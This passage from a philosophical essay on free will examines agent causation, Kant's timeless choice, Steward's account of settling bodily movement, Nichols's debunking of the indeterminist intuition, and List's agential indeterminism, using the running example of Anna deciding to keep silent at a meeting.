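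Pereboom defends agent causation here, although he doubts that anyone has this power. He argues that God keeps everything before the decision the same, but that this doesn't include Anna's use of her power, which is what differs between replays 412 and 413. She causes her silence in one and her retort in the other, and that is what settling the matter would be. He acknowledges that this reply is controversial.

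The reply is consistent, but it works only if saying that a person caused something means more than saying that no event settled it. Even Richard Taylor, who defended agent causation, found it strange. Some philosophers now try to make it less strange by arguing that things, rather than events, are the basic causes throughout nature. But then an electron could also be an undetermined cause of what it does, and nobody thinks an electron has ultimate control. Anna, unlike an electron, has reasons and can reflect on them, but compatibilists can say that too.

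In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen says that free will used to mean leeway freedom, and that philosophers later began to require source freedom too. Agent causation helps most with source freedom, because it makes Anna the source of what she does in every replay, but it does much less to show that she controls which replay she is in.

The Basic Argument also applies to the agent-cause. Like the deeper self that Strawson considered, she acts either from a nature she didn't choose or for no reason that lies in her.

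Levy (2023), in *On Three Arguments Against Metaphysical Libertarianism*, tries to answer this. He imagines Archie, who grows up in a racist family, first hears the case against racism at 15, struggles with it and decides to remain a racist. Levy accepts that Archie did not create his beliefs, values or hatred, but thinks he can create the relationships among them by putting his hatred above his belief that racism is wrong. Levy calls this "relational origination" and thinks it is all that responsibility requires. Archie would have had a reason for either choice, and Levy sees no argument that he needs a further reason for preferring one set of reasons to the other.

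As Levy points out, the two sides disagree about what settles the choices that a person's character leaves open. Strawson thinks that chance does, and Levy thinks that the person can. But Levy's view has an odd consequence. Suppose that Anna's brother had exactly her history, motives and struggle, but put his pride above his friends. Levy could explain why Anna deserves more credit only by saying that they chose differently.

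### Kant's choice outside time

Immanuel Kant tried to stop the regress by placing the choice outside time. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he considers a man who tells a malicious lie. We can trace the lie to a bad upbringing, bad company and a shameless temperament, yet we blame the man as if he had started the whole series of events himself.

Kant thought that both attitudes are right, because a person has two characters. Her empirical character is the regular pattern in her behaviour, and everything she does follows from it. In a later book he wrote that if we knew enough about a person, we could predict her conduct as certainly as an eclipse. Her intelligible character is what she is in herself, apart from how she appears to anyone, including herself. Kant believed that time belongs only to how things appear to us. So Anna's empirical character could express a free choice made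 outside time, which no earlier event could have determined.

This doesn't answer Strawson, because his regress need not run through time. One can still ask by what principle Anna made her timeless choice. Kant recognized the problem in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where he wrote that a person must adopt her most basic principle freely, but that we can't find her ground for adopting it, because that ground would have to be another principle, and so on without end. He therefore called the ground inscrutable, which leaves the regress unresolved.

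The theory also has a strange implication. Anna's temper, her mother's teaching and her grandparents' marriage all helped to form her empirical character. If she is responsible for all of that character through a timeless choice, she seems responsible for events that happened before she was born.

Kant's view is compatible with completely deterministic physics, but it requires a metaphysical theory on which time is not a feature of things as they really are. Kane wants to do without "extra factors", and he counts Kant's noumenal self (the self as it is in itself) among them.

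### Settling what one's body does

The British philosopher Helen Steward thinks that determinism would rule out action itself, not only responsibility. Many philosophers think that a movement is an action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, Steward (2012) replies that nobody has said what the right way is without referring to the agent again. People also fidget and pace without any clear beliefs or desires about doing so.

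On her own account, to act is to settle, at the time, how one's body will move. No matter how good Anna's reasons are or how firm her decision is, she still has to carry it out, and she has the power to do so or not. If the past and the laws of nature had already settled exactly how her body would move, she would have nothing left to settle.

Steward thinks that many animals have this power too. A bored cat that sees a mouse may be unable to stop itself from stalking it, but it can still go one way or another, move a little faster or slower, and pause to look around or not. So an agent need not have been able to avoid doing the kind of thing she did, as long as she could have avoided the particular movements she made. Even if Anna could not have answered back, she might still have settled whether to look at the table or the window while she counted.

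Steward says that agents cause movements, not that they cause their actions. If Anna caused her actions, one could ask how she did it, and the answer "by acting" would start another regress.

This is a way to reject the claim that what people do follows necessarily from how they are, but it gives them much less than ultimate control. The cat settles its own route, yet Steward agrees with nearly everyone else that only human beings are morally responsible. Anna doesn't deserve credit for keeping quiet just because she was free to look out of the window. To deserve it, she would have to settle something that matters morally, and the replay argument would then apply to that.

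Steward's evidence is that, from infancy, people treat animals and other people as sources of their own movement. She cites Shaun Nichols's experiments with children, though the children's answers can be read in other ways. Steward thinks we should presume that this way of thinking is correct unless there is a good argument against it, because it probably evolved by being useful. But it would be just as useful to think of cats and stones differently if cats were determined, because a cat would still move according to what it sees and wants, and a stone would not.

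### What physics would have to supply

Kane's theory requires undetermined events in the brain that affect which choice a torn person makes. Steward's requires that, whenever an animal acts, the physics of its body leaves some of its movements undetermined. Theories of agent causation require both undetermined outcomes and a power by which people settle them.

Physicists have confirmed quantum theory very well, but they disagree on how to interpret it, and only some interpretations are deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there is no good evidence that determinism is true, and little evidence about whether the brain contains the right kind of indeterminism in the right places.

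Pereboom argues that chance in physics would not be enough to make room for agent causation. Suppose the laws give the brain event behind a silence like Anna's a probability of 0.7. Over many thousands of similar cases, we should expect people to keep quiet about 70% of the time. But if each person settles the matter herself, independently of the laws, we have no reason to expect people's choices to match that figure. It would be a "wild coincidence" if they did. If they didn't, brains would depart from the laws that hold everywhere else, and scientists could in principle detect this.

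Clarke denies that free agents have to be exempt from the laws of nature. If the laws also govern how often people cause one decision rather than another, there is no coincidence to explain. But then Anna's use of her power follows fixed odds, and an observer could not tell her record in the replays from the weighted coin's.

Levy also replies that the brain may be the only physical object that can initiate movement. Another reply is that physicalism may be false anyway, because nobody has explained how the brain produces consciousness or how consciousness can affect the physical world. These replies leave room for the power Levy describes, but they provide no evidence that anyone has it.

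Pereboom concludes that people probably lack this kind of free will. He is open to a more modest kind of agent causation, defended by Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin, in which a person herself causes her actions even though the past determines that she will. Agent causation of this kind is compatible with any laws of nature. On this view, Anna would cause her silence but would not have ultimate control over it.

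Van Inwagen doesn't see how an undetermined act could be free, and he calls free will a mystery. He still believes in it because he thinks that people are plainly responsible for some of what they do, and that they couldn't be without free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this view should make us hesitate to blame anyone. If Anna's colleague deserves blame only when the right kind of indeterminism occurred in his brain, and nobody has good evidence that it did, then anyone who blames him risks treating him unjustly.

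## What the origins of the belief say about its truth

Libertarians who can't show that the brain contains the right kind of indeterminism can still point out that many people believe choices are open. If people in several countries judge that Anna could have answered back, perhaps their agreement is evidence that she could. The strength of that evidence depends on how they came to agree. If a hundred people think a shop is shut because they all read the same out-of-date sign, their agreement is no better evidence than the sign itself.

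### Nichols's debunking argument

A debunking explanation accounts for why people hold a belief in a way that would work equally well if the belief were false. Shaun Nichols thinks he has such an explanation of the indeterminist intuition, and he uses it in this argument:

1. People judge that their choices are undetermined because they look inward, find nothing that settled the choice, and assume that they would have found it.
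2. Introspection would not reveal what settled a choice, even if something did.
3. So people would judge their choices undetermined whether or not they were.
4. So the judgement gives no support to libertarianism.

Manuel Vargas, in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes Nichols's own verdict: "our intuition of indeterminism counts for nothing".

Introspection sometimes reveals an influence on a choice, as when a few people in the pill experiment realised that they had blamed the pill. But to notice that a choice was determined, a person would have to see that all the influences together left no alternative. Anna can't observe the state of her whole brain, so she would have missed anything in it that settled her silence. Her failure to find such a cause is therefore not evidence that there was none.

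Nichols argues only that people lack the reason they thought they had for accepting libertarianism, not that it is false. Similarly, if you discover that a quiet smoke alarm has no battery, you lose your evidence that there is no fire, but that doesn't mean the house is burning. Other critics, by contrast, say that libertarianism is incoherent, fits badly with science or needs an extravagant metaphysics, and any of these would be a reason to think it false.

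Vargas therefore thinks Nichols is hasty in saying flatly that people lack free will, even of the libertarian kind. Nichols can justifiably say that the intuition is not well founded, but he only assumes that nobody has libertarian freedom, in order to explore what would follow. Showing that nobody has ultimate control would require something like the Basic Argument, which does not depend on where the belief comes from.

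The first premise is also open to doubt. O'Connor (2019), in *How Do We Know That We Are Free?*, points out that Nichols has no direct evidence for it and offers it as a possible explanation, plausible because nobody has a better one. O'Connor finds it hard to believe that people reach so important a conviction by such an inference, since it is closely tied to holding one another to account. He adds that unconscious influences don't show that choices are determined, because libertarians deny only that such influences together determine every choice. This is true, but Nichols's second premise requires only that people couldn't detect determinism by looking inward, whether or not it is true.

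### Libertarians with other reasons

This argument does little to weaken the view of a libertarian who never relied on introspection. Vargas says it can deal such a view only "a glancing blow". Van Inwagen, for example, infers free will from moral responsibility and then uses the consequence argument to infer indeterminism from free will, and neither step depends on introspection.

Nichols tries to weaken one of the other arguments for incompatibilism. Some philosophers argue that a determined person is no more responsible than someone whom a manipulator secretly controls. Drawing on work by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw, Nichols replies that people excuse the victim because someone is manipulating them, whereas ordinary causes involve no manipulator. Vargas allows that incompatibilists could defend the comparison in other ways, but he thinks that if Nichols is right about the intuition,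 libertarians must explain why anyone should try to vindicate it.

O'Connor offers such an explanation, comparing the belief that people are free with the belief that the physical world follows regular causes. Nobody waits for proof of regular causes before investigating the world, and in his view people likewise start out by treating one another as free. He thinks this belief is justified before there is evidence for it, although evidence could overturn it. He distinguishes it from the belief that choices are undetermined, which some libertarians reach only by arguing that freedom requires indeterminism. Someone who reasons this way does not need Nichols's faulty inference.

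The comparison is not enough to support libertarianism. The belief in regular causes proves useful every day, since anyone who expected fire to burn only now and then would soon be hurt. The belief that people can keep quiet when they have reason to also proves useful. But this second belief would be just as useful if something had settled each choice beforehand, so its success is evidence only for ordinary self-control. The case for indeterminism therefore rests on the consequence argument, which compatibilists dispute.

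Libertarians also disagree about what they should do if scientists discovered that human behaviour is determined. Van Inwagen has written that he would keep his belief in responsibility and give up incompatibilism, because he is less sure of incompatibilism. O'Connor thinks it more reasonable to become less confident of all the beliefs that led to the conclusion that behaviour isn't determined, since the discovery wouldn't show which of them was mistaken. He describes his own position as a bet against deterministic theories of behaviour. If he lost the bet, he would adopt more modest ideas of freedom and responsibility, because he thinks it psychologically impossible to stop holding people responsible altogether.

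### Trusting how choices seem

Other libertarians do rely on experience, as O'Connor did in his earlier work. Bogdan Faul says in *The Epistemic Relevance of the Experience of Libertarian Agency* that anyone who rejects the evidence of experience without sufficient reason will end up doubting everything. He concludes that people really do choose between alternatives and are the sources of their actions.

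Justin Capes, in *Libertarianism and Agentive Experience*, defends a more modest conclusion:

1. If something seems to be so in experience, this gives some justification for believing it, unless there is good reason to distrust the experience.
2. It sometimes seems to people that what they do is at least partly up to them, and that they could have done something else.
3. They have no good reason to distrust this experience.
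4. So they have some justification for believing that they have free will.

Capes thinks people already rely on the first premise in other cases. For example, he believes that he is typing a sentence, and surely part of his justification is that it feels as if he is.

Capes doesn't think that experience supports the rest of libertarianism, the claim that freedom requires indeterminism. Even if Anna plainly felt that nothing determined her choice, and was right, this would show only that some choices are undetermined, which many compatibilists can accept. He argues that no experience could show what freedom requires. But an experience can justify a belief in freedom without showing what freedom requires, just as a person can be justified in believing that there is an apple on the table without seeing the genes that make it an apple.

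The usual objection, which goes back to Spinoza, is that people would have the same feeling of freedom if their choices were determined and they didn't know the causes. Derk Pereboom makes this argument. In an example by the philosopher Carl Hempel, a timid man in a hypnotist's audience gets up and makes a speech because he was told to under hypnosis, and sincerely insists that he chose to do it freely. Capes replies, following Keith Lehrer, that the mere possibility of being deceived doesn't stop a feeling from being evidence. If it did, people couldn't trust their eyes either. The timid man has a reason to distrust his feeling if he knows he has probably been hypnotized, but most people have no such reason.

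Van Inwagen imagined a harder case, in which Martians put a device in everyone's brain at birth that determines all their decisions. Anna can't tell from her experience that she has no such device, so how could that experience support her belief that she is free? Capes answers that it still can, using an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Seeing a striped animal at the zoo is evidence that it is a zebra, even though it is no evidence that the animal isn't a mule with painted stripes.

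The zebra also shows the limits of Capes's argument. Stripes count in favour of a zebra over a lion, because a lion wouldn't have them. They don't count in favour of a zebra over a painted mule, and a visitor can ignore painted mules only because hardly anyone paints a mule. In general, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation on one hypothesis ÷ chance of it on the other)

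Suppose that if Anna chose to keep quiet, she would feel 95 times in 100 that her silence was up to her, whether or not something determined her choice. The feeling then doesn't change the odds that her choice was undetermined. If a spasm had locked her jaw, she might have had the feeling once in 100 times, so the feeling multiplies the odds that she chose to keep quiet, rather than had a spasm, by 95.

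So Capes is right that the experience is evidence. It is strong evidence that Anna acted and that her silence was no accident. But it can't help anyone decide whether something had already settled the act, and nobody knows that determined choices are as rare as painted mules. Capes can answer that there is no good evidence for determinism either, so a person may ignore that possibility. In that case, the reason for ignoring it comes mostly from the lack of evidence for determinism and very little from the feeling.

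Kissel, who is not a libertarian, argues in his 2019 paper that libertarians should treat the experience as data and ask what best explains it. He lists ten ways people appear to be free, including seeming to be active, to be the source of a choice, and to have several courses open. The simplest explanation is that people are the way they seem, just as the best explanation of why someone sees a tree is usually that there is a tree. Kissel thinks that agent causation could explain all ten appearances, while its rivals so far explain only some or none. Saying that the appearances could be an illusion doesn't explain why people have them.

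The complaint about lazy appeals to illusion is fair, but the comparison with trees needs more support. People see a tree because light from it reaches their eyes, and they would stop seeing it if someone felled it. The libertarian needs a process that is similarly sensitive to whether a choice is determined. Kissel mentions a theory on which the sense of agency arises when the sensations following a movement match those the brain predicted. Such a process could let Anna know that she moved her own arm, but it is hard to see how it could let her know that nothing had determined the movement. Kissel acknowledges that a complete account of introspection might explain the appearances without implying anything about whether people have free will.

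### Which explanations would discredit the belief

The explanations of the intuition that choices are undetermined can't all be right about its main source. Deery thinks choices seem undetermined, whereas Horgan and Nichols think choices merely don't seem determined, and that people mistakenly conclude from this that they are undetermined.

A critic of the belief doesn't have to decide between these three explanations. The models that Deery describes would leave out the causes of a choice however many there were. The mistake that Horgan describes could happen in a determined world too. Kissel suggests that people confuse reasons that don't compel with causes that don't compel, and they could also do this in a determined world, because Anna's reasons could leave both options sensible even if her neurons left only one possible. If any of these is the whole explanation, the intuition doesn't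 support the claim that choices are undetermined.

If the belief came mainly from a wish to punish, that would also discredit it, because wanting an offender to suffer has no connection with whether his choice was open. But the small effects that Clark and colleagues found don't show that this is the main source. Smilansky's claim that society benefits from the illusion doesn't bear on whether the belief is true, since he needs other arguments to show that it is an illusion.

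Knobe's proposal that people picture the self as standing outside causes doesn't by itself discredit the belief that choices are not fully caused. It explains what people believe about Anna's silence by a more general belief about persons, and a critic would still have to explain where that general belief came from. Children may well have good evidence that people can refuse ice cream. Only the further step from "she can refuse" to "nothing settles whether she will" would lack support.

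Even a successful explanation of how people acquire the belief may not apply to everyone who holds it. Someone may have picked it up as a child through bad reasoning, then later read van Inwagen and found his argument convincing. How they first came to believe it doesn't count against the reason they have now.

The same test applies to people who are sure that every choice *is* determined. If people would feel Nichols's "explanatory compulsion" whether or not every event had a cause, the feeling is no better evidence for determinism than Anna's introspection is against it.

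### What "free will" can still refer to

If nobody has ultimate control, whether anybody has free will depends partly on what "free will" refers to. When people find that they were wrong about something, they sometimes correct the belief and sometimes conclude that the thing doesn't exist. Physicists still believed in atoms after learning how to split them, although the Greek word means "uncuttable". But when people stopped believing in magic, they concluded that there had never been any witches.

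Nichols holds that there are several legitimate conventions for what "free will" refers to. The claim that people have free will is literally true under one convention and literally false under another. According to the bookseller Akademika's description of *Bound*, practical considerations should decide which to affirm. In some contexts it may be right to punish an offender because he deserves it, and in others to excuse him because he lacked the freedom that incompatibilists demand.

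Vargas doubts that this makes much difference. Nichols defends moral anger and retribution, and thinks people can drop their belief in undetermined choice without giving up either, so his denial of free will changes only how people talk. Nichols says it can be useful to remind ourselves that we lack undetermined agency, especially when we are too eager to punish, but Vargas points out that a compatibilist can say the same thing. The flexibility of the words doesn't help a believer in ultimate control either, because if nobody has that power, no convention can make it true that somebody does.

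In *Free Will as a Psychological Accomplishment*, Nahmias treats free will as a set of capacities, and Anna used all seven on his list. At the meeting she noticed that she had something to decide, imagined several things she might do, and judged them by what she cared about, turning her attention away from the pleasure of the retort. She decided to stay silent, formed an intention to do so, and used willpower when the urge returned. During her year of practice she had used the remaining capacity, which is to build habits and arrange one's surroundings so as to act well later without much thought.

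People have these capacities to different degrees and have better or worse opportunities to use them. Nahmias mentions experiments in which the presence of passive bystanders kept some people from realising that someone needed their help. He also says that for most of history, women's upbringing kept them from imagining many of the options that men had. People who can't think of a better option, or who lack the self-control to take it, are less free, and they are often the ones who choose badly. So the people we most want to blame are often less responsible than we suppose. Nahmias accepts this odd result and recommends that we forgive such people more readily and help them develop the capacities they lack.

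Nahmias's view keeps more of the original belief than it may appear to. He argues that even if determinism is true, for some decisions nothing in the distant past is a better explanation than the person's own imagining and weighing of options. In this sense, Anna's silence did come from her. But if determinism is true, she couldn't have spoken given exactly the same past and laws of nature, and Nahmias admits that his account of what it means to be able to do otherwise won't satisfy many incompatibilists. His seven capacities also don't include choosing the values a person starts with.

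Evidence also bears on Nahmias's view. If psychologists found that people mostly invent reasons for what they were going to do anyway, he would conclude that people have less free will than they think. The stocking buyers who denied that the stockings' position had influenced them are therefore a problem for him as well as for libertarians, but a smaller one, because he can say they were less free on that occasion.

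### Options that are open at one level

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, Christian List defends the open alternatives that Nahmias gives up. He thinks free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and mental states that can cause one's actions. He argues that people can have all three even if physics is deterministic, because the same system can be deterministic under one description and indeterministic under another.

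Suppose that three arrangements of the particles in Anna's brain, *a*, *b* and *c*, all amount to the same state of mind, in which she is angry, remembers her promise and wants to keep her friends. Under the laws of physics, *a* and *b* lead her to stay silent, and *c* leads her to retort. Each arrangement has only one possible future, so the particles behave deterministically. But Anna's state of mind has two possible futures, because it could exist in any of the three arrangements. List calls this agential indeterminism.

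One objection is that the second future is only a product of ignorance, since anyone who knew the arrangement would know what Anna was going to do. List replies that psychological indeterminism depends on whether a psychological state fixes later psychological states, and this one does not. He thinks we should take the psychological description as seriously as the physical one, because the human and social sciences can't explain behaviour without treating people as agents who choose between available options. The absence of such choices from physics doesn't show that they aren't real, since physics doesn't mention unemployment either.

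In a comment on *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, a shorter version of List's case on The Brains Blog, Jesús Zamora objected that explanations of choice need only options that people imagine. List answers that decision theorists distinguish the options a person has from the ones she pays attention to, so by "options" they must mean ones that are really available. This shows how decision theorists use the word, but someone could accept their theories and still think that "available" means "would happen if she chose it".

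If physics is deterministic and Anna's brain was in arrangement *a*, she would keep quiet in all thousand replays if God put every particle back where it was. If he restored only her state of mind, using any arrangement of particles that would produce it, she might answer back in some of them. The Utah students thought that Mary could have ordered something else even if *everything* before her decision had been the same. That includes the particles, so List's view can't make their belief true if physics is deterministic. But if Anna means only that her state of mind, including her anger and her promise, did not settle what she would do, List's view could make her right. His evidence for that view comes from the sciences of behaviour, so Nichols's argument about introspection doesn't apply to it.

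Ville Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, argues that List may have combined the worst features of both sides. The state of the particles still allows Anna only one future, and she has less control because her state of mind leaves open that she will do something she has every reason not to do. If she sees clearly that silence is better, the chance that she will shout anyway doesn't benefit her.

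List and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz answer that an option can be possible for a person even if she doesn't endorse it. On their view, if Anna endorses silence and her intention makes the difference to what she does, her silence is her own choice and not luck. Kokko replies that if the whole process of endorsing and choosing is indeterministic, Anna still lacks control over it. He suggests that the step from a person's reasons to her choice could be deterministic, and that the openness that freedom requires lies elsewhere in her psychology.

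List's view also depends on what psychology finds. He concedes that the kind of free will he defends would not exist if the best theories of human behaviour turned out to be deterministic.

But even if those theories leave both options open, this doesn't give Anna ultimate control. If physics is deterministic and she shouts in one replay of her state of mind but keeps quiet in another, the replays differ because of an arrangement of particles that she didn't choose and knows nothing about. In this paper, List also sets aside the objection that nobody is responsible for the character and motives from which they choose. Anna's state of mind may have left her free to speak, but she didn't create the love for her friends that made her want to keep quiet.
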